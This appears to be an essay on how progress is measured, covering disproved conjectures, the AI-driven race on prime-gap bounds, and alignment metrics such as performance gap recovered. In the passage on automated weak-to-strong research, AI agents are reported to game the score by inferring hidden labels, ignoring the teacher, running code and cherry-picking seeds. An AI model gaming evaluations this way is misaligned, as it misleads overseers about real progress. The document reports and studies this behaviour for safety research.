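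Theory had given better guidance than computation. Albert Ingham showed in 1942 that either conjecture would force infinitely many exact whole-number relations among the heights $\gamma$, which nobody had any reason to expect. Mertens may also have been partly right. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that $|M(x)|$ eventually stays below $x^{1/2+\varepsilon}$ for every $\varepsilon>0$, so if the hypothesis is true, his exponent of 1/2 was correct up to $\varepsilon$. It is also unknown whether $|M(x)|$ always stays below some larger constant times $\sqrt{x}$.

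### Unit distances

Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart on a line give $n-1$ pairs, and a suitably scaled square grid eventually gives more than any fixed multiple of $n$. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every $\varepsilon>0$ the number of pairs is at most $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ once $n$ is large. The natural measure of progress on the upper bound was its exponent, which could be brought arbitrarily close to 1 if the conjecture were true. Erdős proved a bound with exponent 3/2, and Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered it to 4/3 in 1984. For a million points, ignoring constants, this reduced the bound from a billion pairs to a hundred million.

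László Székely later found a very short proof of the second bound. He drew a circle of radius 1 around each point. If there are $u$ unit distances, each one puts two points on each other's circles, so the points cut the circles into about $2u$ arcs. He treated these arcs as edges joining the points. A drawing with $e$ edges and $n$ points must contain at least about $e^3/64n^2$ crossings when $e$ is well above $n$. But two circles meet at most twice, so there are at most $n^2$ crossings. Therefore $(2u)^3/64n^2\le n^2$, which makes $u$ at most about $2n^{4/3}$.

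The proof is limited because it uses very little about circles. According to Prime Reboot, which carries a copy of the Erdős Problems page, Pavel Valtr found another way of measuring distance in the plane for which some sets of points have about $n^{4/3}$ unit distances. The 1984 method covers that case too, so it can't give a smaller exponent. Senger's *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026) presents an attempt to get below 4/3 that he worked on mostly from 2015 to 2021, before he got stuck.

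In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture with a construction that generalises Erdős's grid of whole-number points. In Erdős's grid, 65 is a useful squared distance because $65=1^2+8^2=4^2+7^2$. Changing the signs and order of these numbers gives a point well inside the grid 16 neighbours at distance $\sqrt{65}$, and shrinking the grid by a factor of $\sqrt{65}$ makes these unit distances. Multiplying $65=5\cdot13$ by another prime that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, such as 17, doubles the number of neighbours to 32. But the grid has to grow to fit the longer distance, and the available primes keep getting larger, so the gain fades and the exponent tends to 1.

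The new construction avoids running out of small primes. A grid point is a Gaussian integer $a+bi$, and 5 is useful because it splits there as $(2+i)(2-i)$. In a larger number system of degree $2f$, a single prime such as 101 can split into $f$ pairs of factors, and each pair multiplies the number of available steps. These steps have size 1 in all of the system's $f$ complex coordinates. One takes the numbers whose coordinates all lie within some fixed distance $R$ of the origin (and whose denominators are bounded), and then keeps only one coordinate of each, which gives a point in the plane. If there are at most $A^f$ points and at least $B^f$ unit distances, the exponent is at least

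$$\frac{\log B}{\log A},$$

which is a fixed number above 1 if $B>A$.

This could fail in two ways. The factors are ideal numbers like Kummer's, and if they fall into many classes, fewer steps are usable. The points might also be too spread out for the steps to connect many of them. Both losses depend on a number called the discriminant. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s that some infinite towers of number systems have discriminants that grow only exponentially with the degree, and the splitting prime can outweigh that growth.

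The model's proof gave no value for the gain in the exponent. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) simplified the argument and obtained an exponent of about $1+6\times10^{-38}$. Within days, *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) raised this to 1.014 by sharpening every step. The web page *Erdős unit distance exponent* lists later refinements up to about 1.036. Sawin also proved that this way of building the sets can't give an exponent above about 1.243.

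No upper bound with an exponent below 1.014 can be true, so no one could ever have proved the conjectured bound. The upper bound of $n^{4/3}$ is still a theorem. *Erdős Distance Results for k-Degenerate Graphs with m Edges* (Barnwal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI preprint of 23 September that lowers its exponent by a small fixed amount.

Mathematicians had several reasons to believe the conjecture:

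- Nobody had beaten the grid in eighty years. But Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, thinks that most of the effort went into proving the conjecture.
- Noga Alon, Matija Bucić and Lisa Sauermann had proved a comparable bound for typical ways of measuring distance, which Morrison, in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, gives as part of the reason for the belief. But ordinary distance is not typical. Its square is $x^2+y^2$, and this is what connects it to the Gaussian integers.
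- One of the conjecture's consequences had turned out to be true. If no distance can occur much more than $n$ times, the roughly $n^2/2$ pairs must have nearly $n$ different distances among them. Larry Guth and Nets Katz proved this, and Timothy Gowers says it helped persuade him that a proof of the stronger statement would follow.

Some people did look for a counterexample. Jacob Tsimerman had tried number systems of bounded degree. Sawin explains in the same collection of remarks that the natural construction in any fixed number system gives the same growth rate as Erdős's grid, so nothing suggests that a different system would help. The gain appears only when the degree goes to infinity. Melanie Matchett Wood suspects that a group with the right expertise could have found a counterexample in about the time it spent checking this one, but nobody had a reason to assemble such a group.

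### The Jacobian conjecture

The next conjecture is about polynomial maps, which take $n$ complex numbers to $n$ others by polynomial formulas. For example, the map that takes $(x,y)$ to $(x,\,y+x^2)$ has an inverse that takes $(x,y)$ to $(x,\,y-x^2)$. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map sends nearby points to different places, but it may send distant points to the same place. For instance, the non-polynomial map that takes $(x,y)$ to $(e^x,\,ye^{-x})$ has determinant 1 everywhere, but adding $2\pi i$ to $x$ doesn't change the result. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939 in its usual form, is that every polynomial map with a nonzero constant determinant has a polynomial inverse.

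Stuart Wang proved it in 1980 for maps of degree 2 in any number of variables. The main step fits in one line. If $F$ has degree 2, then for any two points $a$ and $b$

$$F(b)-F(a)=DF\!\left(\tfrac{a+b}2\right)(b-a),$$

where $DF$ is the matrix of derivatives. In one variable this is just $b^2-a^2=2\cdot\frac{a+b}2\cdot(b-a)$. A matrix with a nonzero determinant sends only zero to zero, so $F(a)=F(b)$ forces $a=b$, and a general theorem then supplies the polynomial inverse.

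In 1982 Hyman Bass, Edwin Connell and David Wright showed that it would be enough to prove the conjecture for maps of degree 3. Suppose a component of the map contains a product $PQ$ of high degree. We can add two new variables $u$ and $v$, replace them by $u+P$ and $v+Q$, and subtract $(u+P)(v+Q)$ from that component. This replaces $PQ$ with $-uv-uQ-vP$, which has lower degree, and the new map has an inverse exactly when the old one does. Repeating this step brings every map down to degree 3. It can't bring every map down to degree 2, because a cubic term can only be split into a quadratic factor and a linear one, and multiplying the quadratic factor by a new variable gives degree 3 again.

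By 1982 there was a proof for degree 2, and a proof for degree 3 would have proved the whole conjecture. Anyone measuring progress by degree would have said that one step remained. In 1983, Tzuong-Tsieng Moh verified the conjecture for two variables up to degree 100.

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, who later announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, posted a counterexample in three variables. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that Alpöge gave credit to Akhil Mathew for suggesting the question and to Claude Fable, an AI system, for work behind the map. It takes $(x,y,z)$ to the three values

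$$\begin{aligned}&(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\&y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy),\\&2x-3x^2y-x^3z.\end{aligned}$$

Its determinant is $-2$ everywhere, but it sends $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$, $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}2)$ and $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}2)$ to the same point, $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$. Anyone can check this by hand.

The counterexample is hard to find by brute force. The map has degree 7, so its Jacobian determinant could have degree 18, and more than 1,300 coefficients have to cancel. The three polynomials have only 360 coefficients in total. Tao concludes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026) that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed, and he explains where the counterexample comes from.

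The explanation starts with the map that multiplies a linear polynomial $L$ by a quadratic polynomial $Q$ to give the cubic $LQ$. A typical cubic has three roots, any of which could be the root of $L$, so three different pairs give the same cubic. However, if the root of $L$ differs from both roots of $Q$, a small change to the cubic moves each root only slightly, and one can still tell which root belongs to $L$. The map therefore sends nearby pairs to different cubics but some distant pairs to the same cubic, as a counterexample must.

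This map goes from five dimensions to four. One equation fixes how to share a constant factor between $L$ and $Q$, and another fixes one coefficient of the cubic, which leaves three dimensions on each side. For one choice of the second equation, the curved three-dimensional set of pairs $(L, Q)$ is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, with three polynomial coordinates. Tao verifies this by calculation but says he has no fully satisfactory geometric reason for it. In these coordinates, the multiplication map is essentially Alpöge's.

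Part of the lesson seems to be that the conjecture failed for a natural reason that its partial results didn't address. Wang's identity holds only in degree 2, and Moh's theorem concerns only two variables. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) extends the construction to every larger number of variables, with maps that send as many points as one likes to the same point. The conjecture is still open in two variables, so Moh's theorem is still a partial result toward something that could be true.

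### Theorems and evidence

All the partial results in these cases remained true, and some gained a new use. The reduction of 1982 was meant to simplify a proof of the Jacobian conjecture, but it also applies to counterexamples. It implies that the counterexample of degree 7 gives rise to one of degree 3 in more variables, and *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture* (2026) cites one in twelve variables. Several other conjectures were known to imply the Jacobian conjecture, so the counterexample disproved them too.

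The partial results lost their value as evidence, though most had little to begin with. A result supports a conjecture only to the extent that it would have been less likely if the conjecture were false. The upper bound of $n^{4/3}$ provides no such support, because it holds whether the true exponent is 1 or 1.2. The checks of Mertens's conjecture provide almost none, since anyone who understood the waves would have expected them to succeed in either case. A finite check is stronger evidence when any counterexample would probably be small. Checking Pólya's conjecture up to a million was weaker evidence than it seemed, because nothing about the problem suggested that the first failure would appear by then.

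Scoring partial results by how much of the gap they close makes the problem worse, because the gap is measured as if the conjecture were true. The bound of 4/3 closes a third of the distance from 3/2 to the conjectured exponent of 1. But the true exponent lies somewhere from 1.014 to slightly below 4/3, so the bound closes between 34% and almost 100% of the distance that can be closed. For matrix multiplication, the true exponent is known to be 9/4. On a scale from the school method's exponent of 3 to the conjectured 2, that scores 75%, the highest score any algorithm can reach.

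The gap between the best upper and lower bounds is a safer measure of progress, since it doesn't depend on which value people expect. For unit distances, the bounds on the exponent were 1 and 4/3, and Sawin's lower bound of 1.014 narrowed the gap by about 4%. But the first explicit gain, of $6\times10^{-38}$, had already refuted the conjecture. Distance to an endpoint measures progress only if the endpoint can be reached, and for an alignment target that is usually an assumption too.

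## Who gets credit for a better number, and what happens when people race for it?

People have twice raced to lower the bound on $H_1$. The first race, in 2013, produced a sieve that number theorists now teach to graduate students. During the second, in 2026, three AI companies made announcements within about a day of each other, and people argued publicly over whether such records still benefit mathematics.

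### What mathematicians say they value

William Thurston, a geometer who won the Fields Medal in 1982, argued in the essay "On proof and progress in mathematics" (1994) that mathematicians' job is to advance human understanding of mathematics. Proving theorems is one way to do this. Thurston thought mathematicians put too much weight on "theorem-credits", the recognition that goes to whoever proves a result first.

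Part of the argument came from experience. In the 1970s Thurston quickly proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which divide a space into thin layers like the pages of a book. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field, and some advised students to stay away because Thurston was cleaning it out. Thurston didn't think the subject was exhausted. Other people could cite the results in Thurston's papers, but couldn't learn the thinking behind them from the papers. When Thurston moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into lecture notes and shared background, and that subject grew.

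Tao's essay "What is good mathematics?" (2007) lists about twenty qualities that good work can have, including problem-solving, technique, exposition and taste. Tao warns that a field can decline if mathematicians pursue only one or two of them, for instance by solving unrelated problems with ad hoc methods. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, gives a more practical reason to care about understanding. People who lack it often can't work out which question they need answered, so they can't just ask mathematicians for answers.

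Understanding is hard to measure, though, while anyone can see that 246 is less than 600.

### What the first race rewarded

In the first race, journals and prizes mostly followed the ideas rather than the numbers.

| Work | Bound on $H_1$ | Journal | Later prizes include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım | 16 (conditional) | Annals of Mathematics, 2009 | Cole Prize, 2014 |
| Zhang | 70,000,000 | Annals of Mathematics, 2014 | Cole Prize and MacArthur Fellowship, 2014 |
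| Polymath8a | 4,680 | Algebra & Number Theory, 2014 | – |
| Maynard | 600 | Annals of Mathematics, 2015 | Cole Prize, 2020; Fields Medal, 2022 |
| Polymath8b | 246 | Research in the Mathematical Sciences, 2014 | – |

The Annals is among the most prestigious journals in mathematics. Of the three papers it published, the first bounded $H_1$ only on the assumption of the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, Zhang's had by far the largest bound, and Maynard's bound lasted only a few months. The record that stood for twelve years appeared in a much newer journal. (Maynard's Fields Medal also recognised other work.)

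The people who worked on the record knew it might not help their careers. In *The "Bounded Gaps Between Primes" Polymath Project* (Polymath, 2014), ten participants and followers describe the experience. Pace Nielsen didn't have tenure and wasn't sure a tenure committee would count the work as co-authorship. Maynard, who had no permanent position, expected hiring committees might give little credit for it. Some of Gergely Harcos's colleagues thought people shouldn't put much effort into a paper published under a pseudonym, though Harcos found that this one attracted far more attention than the rest of his work.

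The participants also had other reasons to take part. Tao was busy with a project that would take months or years, while ten minutes on prime gaps gave him a chance to hold the "world record", however briefly. Maynard liked that progress was clearly measured in numbers and that he could work on the problem in short bursts. Harcos had just learned that his grant proposals would be rejected and wanted a change. Several people called the work addictive. Wouter Castryck, who searched for narrow tuples, was a little disappointed when other teams shortened the tuples so much that nobody needed these search methods any more.

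The race also made people read Zhang's proof. According to Tao, the first improvements required reading only the first two pages of the paper, and the next ones required the following twenty or so. Within a few weeks the group was publicly working on every part of the argument, and Tao was explaining it in blog posts. Andrew Gibson, an undergraduate, joined classmates in a weekly seminar on the background. Philippe Michel doubts that he and three colleagues would ever have published their technical improvement to one of Zhang's estimates without the project.

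Tao wrote at the time that the Polymath participants were fortunate to have such a simple statistic as a proxy for technical progress. The statistic worked well partly because the project had two stated goals, to lower the bound and to understand the argument, and work on one usually helped with the other.

### Thirteen days in 2026

The second race began on 22 August 2026, when theHigherGeometer passed on a rumour that an AI company had lowered the bound "significantly" and was holding back the result for marketing reasons, perhaps until it released a new model. Su's account to 韩 partly fits this. GPT-6 Astra had produced its first improvement a week earlier, and OpenAI announced a bound of 186 in the week it released the model. But OpenAI spent some of the time in between verifying the proof and finishing the paper.

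梦晨 (2026), in *陶哲轩：假如AI早来20年，张益唐还在刷盘子*, recounts that Stadlmann had been working on the problem for two years without AI tools. Citing Wikipedia, the article says she had a first proof months earlier and was still strengthening it when she heard that OpenAI was about to publish. She then released what she had because she couldn't compete with a company's computing power.

The hurry is visible in the paper. Stadlmann writes that she developed the more general results to prove better bounds, but lacked the time to do so. She promises to upload the full code once she has time to add comments. She still begins the final section by announcing the end of a proof of the old record, 246.

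Three days later Axiom announced 212, and Anthropic and OpenAI followed with 188 and 186. (梦晨 gives 220 for Axiom and 260 for Anthropic's model, but Axiom's paper proves 212, and 260 would have been worse than the 2014 bound.) theHigherGeometer linked to a thread by Tao and agreed that it was an "unedifying spectacle".

It is hard to say even who reached 240 first. Su had the bound on 15 August but didn't publish it, and Stadlmann had her first proof before that. Mathematicians usually credit whoever publishes first, which makes the result hers. That rule also gave her a reason to post a less developed paper. A list of records shows her bound as the best for about three days, but Axiom's team acknowledged that the bound of 212 rests on her ideas. Tao praised her paper as an outstanding effort in the spirit of Polymath8b and noted that she had worked alone and with conventional numerical methods.

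The argument soon spread beyond prime gaps. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes the debate that followed over how much credit belonged to people and how much to machines. The next day Willison (2026) quoted a warning from Tao that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to "flatten" it. Researchers may therefore stop sharing promising directions, which Tao said would do serious long-term damage.

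Stadlmann responded to a rumour by publishing early. Another researcher in her position might instead keep the method secret until others could improve little on it. Either choice would make sense for the researcher, but other people would learn less from an early paper than from a finished one, and secrecy would delay what they learn.

### What if the companies had existed in 2005?

Tao made the longer-term worry concrete with a thought experiment. Suppose that AI companies like today's, competing on benchmarks, had already existed when Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım introduced their method. 梦晨 summarises how Tao imagined the following years:

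- 2005: Within a month, several companies spend millions of dollars on computing and bring the bound down to the low three digits. Progress then stalls, and they move on to the next benchmark.
- The next few years: People regard the problem as saturated, since any further progress would take enormous amounts of computing. Hardly anyone is willing or able to digest the AI-generated arguments. Nobody turns them into a properly written paper, and they never reach a classroom or a textbook.
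- Around 2010: One of the few mathematicians left in the area extracts something equivalent to Maynard's sieve from hundreds of pages of this material, but keeps it secret because publishing it would set off another rush.
- 2012: Even with the latest AI tools, this mathematician can't prove the twin prime conjecture, and gives up without publishing the partial results.
- 2013: Zhang is still working in a sandwich shop, and Maynard has gone into a different area.
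- 2026: Tao wrote only question marks.

(The real Zhang had worked in a sandwich shop in the 1990s, but was a university lecturer by 2013.)

In this imagined history, the bound is better from 2005 to 2013 than it was in reality, so a chart of $H_1$ would make the imagined history look more successful. But hardly anyone in it knows Maynard's sieve, which in reality became a standard tool for other problems about primes.

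Tao explained the difference with Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The bound on prime gaps used to be a reasonable measure of understanding, because people had to understand the existing proofs well to improve on them, and then had to explain the improvement to get credit. If a company can lower the bound without anyone learning much, the new bound is weaker evidence that anyone understands more.

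*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on 11 September, contains a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, including Maynard and Viazovska, that makes the same point more generally. Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the solution, ideally until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and warn that producing solutions ever faster could work against that understanding.

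Tao doesn't think using AI makes this unavoidable. He objects to specific choices, such as making no effort to help people understand a result, not working with experts in the field, and not submitting papers for peer review. He now considers the benchmark focus of 2025 fairly harmless, because the tools at the time couldn't solve whole problems by themselves.

The thought experiment depends heavily on the assumption that hardly anyone digests the AI proofs, which so far has been only partly true. Within about a month of the announcement of 186, Kapila had applied its larger set of divisors to groups of three primes. Tao himself explained where the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture comes from, and several mathematicians simplified and strengthened the disproof of the unit distance conjecture. People seem willing to digest a proof when the result is famous enough.

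In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) counts 372 results in 719 files in the collection OpenAI released on 6 October. Huiberts finds the proofs very hard to follow and the attribution inadequate, and says that some of the work contains errors serious enough for a retraction. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, Calegari (2026) is much more impressed by the mathematics and calls the release a watershed, but agrees that the papers are "atrociously written". Thurston's experience with foliations is probably the closest real precedent for what Tao fears, and there one mathematician working quickly was enough to make others leave the field.

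### What can be said for records?

Su is a statistician who chose the problem to test a new model. He regards 186 as a real technical advance that doesn't address the main obstacle. He told 韩 that he gave the model only simple prompts and that it found the idea for getting below 246 by itself. He thinks AI does well on such problems because they are clearly stated and their answers are easy to check. He added that a beautiful solution to a subproblem doesn't guarantee an answer to the original scientific question, so people should put more effort into choosing problems and checking results.

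Huiberts's position is close to Tao's. They seem to differ mainly over whether it is acceptable to use a field's open problems as a test. Huiberts thinks that whoever proves a theorem must at least explain what they did and which steps are new. The 186 paper partly meets this standard. It is 38 pages long, and Su could point to the proposition that contains the main new step.

Even if Tao's criticism is right, records help people without a reputation, because nobody has to judge whether an idea is deep or elegant. Tao was sceptical when he first heard of Zhang's result, partly because Zhang had published little in the area for over a decade. But the result's acceptance depended on whether the proof was correct.

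A numerical target can also expose the weakness of a method. Polymath8b's participants wanted to improve Maynard's conditional bound of 12, which meant raising a certain ratio for four shifts above 2. Over several weeks they raised it from 1.845 to 1.937 and then 1.951, and Tao compared this period to Zeno's paradox. They then found the epsilon trick, which raised the ratio to 2.018. If they had only wanted to understand the sieve better, they could easily have written up 1.951 and stopped.

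Tao's example of AI work that added understanding is problem 1026 on the Erdős Problems website, which a group of people solved in late 2025 with the help of several AI systems. From a list of $n$ different positive numbers, one picks some, keeping their order, so that they only increase or only decrease. The problem is to find the largest share of the list's sum that one can always collect this way, whatever the numbers are.

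A picture gives most of the answer. Let $S$ be the largest sum that one can collect. For each number $x_i$, let $a_i$ be the largest sum of an increasing selection that ends at $x_i$, and $b_i$ the same for decreasing selections. Draw a square of side $x_i$ with its top right corner at $(a_i,b_i)$. If a later number $x_j$ is larger than $x_i$, we can add it to the increasing selection, so $a_j\ge a_i+x_j$ and its square lies entirely to the right of the first one. If $x_j$ is smaller, its square lies entirely above. The squares therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a square of side $S$. Comparing areas, and then using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gives

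$$\sum x_i^2\le S^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad S\ge\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum x_i .$$

With four numbers, for example, one can always collect at least half of the total. This guaranteed share is the best possible when $n$ is a perfect square. For other $n$, the exact share depends on how well $n$ squares fit into a larger one, and an existing theorem about packing squares provided the answer.

One AI system proved the perfect-square case in Lean. Tao used another to compute small cases, and people guessed the general formula from those. Somebody then noticed the connection with packing. The final result is a formula, but the participants also learned that two of Erdős's problems are closely related. They worked in public, as Polymath had.

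### Should explanations earn credit too?

On 5 September, Tao (2026) proposed that AI companies compete to be the first to announce a new mathematical insight, instead of the first to solve a problem. This would require some way of recognising an insight. In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026), who makes videos about mathematics, suggests one that could also apply to people. He wants universities to credit a new and compelling "motivated explanation" much as they have credited the proof of an open problem.

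A motivated explanation, as Sanderson uses the term, mainly aims to answer the question "how would you think of that?" A proof usually starts with definitions, and every statement in it has to be correct. A motivated explanation introduces a definition only after showing the reader the problem it solves, and it may start from a wrong idea and then repair it. For prime gaps, it might begin with the older weights, show why they never quite work, and then introduce Maynard's.

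Sanderson accepts that this is less clear-cut than proof, and that "there will never be Lean for motivated explanations". But he thinks a practical test is to ask whether the reader can see where each new idea came from. He also acknowledges a bias, since he explains mathematics for a living, though he works outside academia and wouldn't benefit from the credit himself.

One of Sanderson's examples is *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, in which experts introduce their fields. Timothy Gowers, who edited it, estimated that the book took about half his working time for five years. He said that people with a Fields Medal feel freer to take on such projects. Sanderson thinks it's a shame that anyone should need a medal to feel justified in taking them on.

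Other mathematicians writing on Tao's blog that autumn suggested different remedies. Stange and Harriss (2026), in *Illustration beyond Proof*, argue for mathematical illustration as another contribution beyond proof. Calegari wants mathematicians to change how they hire, publish and train students, because they have far more control over this than over how AI companies behave. Huiberts thinks whoever proves a result already has a duty to explain it, and that journals can enforce this by sending back papers that don't. Karthik C. S., Sahai and Xue (2026), in *Egoless Mathematics in the AI Era*, question whether the worth of mathematics should depend so much on producing results and demonstrating individual ability. If they are right, a new kind of credit might leave much of the problem unsolved.

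Goodhart's law would presumably apply to explanations too. If hiring committees started counting them, people and AI models could produce any number of plausible stories about how someone might have thought of an idea. A reader can tell fairly quickly whether such a story is clear, but not whether it will help anyone find the next idea. Maynard's sieve did help people find new ideas, but this only became clear after years of work by others.

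## What does a gap-closed score in alignment measure, and which mathematical pattern does it follow?

Suppose a small AI model answers 60% of some test questions correctly, while a larger model that trained on correct answers gets 80%. We then take a fresh copy of the larger model and train it on the small model's answers, mistakes included. If this copy gets 72%, it has covered 12 of the 20 points between the other two, a share of 0.6. This share is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

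$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{strong model with weak labels}-\text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct labels}-\text{weak model}}=\frac{72-60}{80-60}=0.6.$$

A PGR of 0 means the strong model performed no better than the weak model that produced its labels, the answers it trained on. A PGR of 1 means the mistakes in those labels did not lower its performance.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced performance gap recovered (PGR) in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Developers train assistants such as ChatGPT largely by having people rate their answers, which works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, people can't reliably judge whether the code is safe to run. This problem is hard to study directly, so the paper has a weak model supervise a strong one, which puts the weak model in roughly the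 same position as those people. The researchers know the correct answers, so they can check what the strong model learned.

The strong model might copy its supervisor's mistakes. Researchers hope that it has already learned a lot about the task from its earlier training on text, so the weak labels only have to show it the intended behavior.

### What OpenAI found in 2023

Burns and colleagues used a series of models related to GPT-4, the largest with about ten million times the training compute of the smallest. On 22 language datasets, covering topics such as ethics and common sense, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. With the smallest supervisor, though, the largest student's median PGR was only about 25%. The team then also rewarded the student during training for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the supervisor's labels, which raised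 the median to nearly 80%.

On chess puzzles, PGR could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. Training a chain of models, each on labels from a slightly smaller one, helped.

In the third task, the student had to predict which of several chatbot responses a person would prefer. This task was the closest to real alignment work, because developers use such predictions to train assistants. Plain training recovered only about 10% of the gap. An extra round of training on the text of the conversations, without the preference labels, added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

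None of these methods worked on every task, and the students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, accuracy on the third task often rose at first and then fell before the student had gone through the training data once.

Later researchers kept the measure. For example, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same three models and the same formula.

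### Agents that search for a higher PGR

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work as agents trying to raise PGR. Each agent had its own workspace, but they shared findings and code. They could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and get a PGR back, but they couldn't see the correct labels. The weak teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student had 4 billion. Their main task was to pick the better of two chat responses.

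Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about \$18,000. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without such suggestions soon settled on similar ideas and reached a bit less than three times the human score.

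One method, which scored 0.78, shows how a student can do better than its labels. It prompts the untrained strong model to choose the better of two responses, using several wordings and both orders of the responses. It then estimates how reliable the weak teacher is on each kind of example, and combines the teacher's label with the strong model's choice. The student trains on these combined labels, and its predictions help correct the labels for the next round.

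The researchers then applied the two best methods to new tasks, allowing only the settings to change. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the human baseline for code. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

In a test with Anthropic's production training system, Claude Sonnet 4 improved by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues say it was the one that scored 0.78, so the 0.97 method may never have been tested on the production system. Wen and colleagues suspect they didn't draw out the model's own opinion well enough, since they tried only one simple way of asking for it.

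The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics, one ignored the teacher after noticing that the most common answer to a question was usually correct. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best, or worked out some of the hidden labels from changes in the score. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and agents found new ones after the environment was patched, so the results on new tasks are better evidence than the score of 0.97.

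### Ten failures with benchmarks

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, applied a similar system to faults that people actually observe in AI models:

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request because of how someone disguised it |
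| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
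| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train a small open model so that it scored better on three to five benchmarks. The score on a benchmark is again a share of a gap,

$$\frac{\text{score after training}-\text{score before}}{1-\text{score before}},$$

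where 1 is a perfect result. Going from 0.4 to 0.7, for instance, closes half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven progress. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4, and if any benchmark fails to improve, the whole score is zero.

The score rose for all ten failures, but by very different amounts. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. On sycophancy, scores in a set of comparison runs were below 30%.

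The human figures come from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to propose an idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which researchers proposed ideas. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The result is better evidence about the value of making many attempts than about the quality of the agents' ideas.

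For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the team selected for further testing worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced failures in nearly all tests with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour in another. The improvement didn't generalise when agents optimised for a single benchmark instead of several.

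The training probably made the models worse at following instructions. Their scores for this fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was small enough to be due to chance, and the team's check would have rejected a method only for a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points. But if the training had no real effect, the probability of all ten scores falling would be about one in a thousand.

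Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to production. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. With about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. This is more encouraging than the April test on Sonnet 4, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for this audit, while Anthropic's own training has to deal with many other problems.

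### Mostly optimisation

In the mathematical cases, the first question about a better bound was whether it came from a new method. The closest equivalent to a first bound here is OpenAI's finding that PGR was positive in nearly every setting, since it wasn't obvious in advance that a student would outperform the teacher whose mistakes it was training on. The confidence method that then raised PGR to nearly 80% was an adaptation that, as Burns and colleagues note, closely resembles a known technique for learning from partly labelled data.

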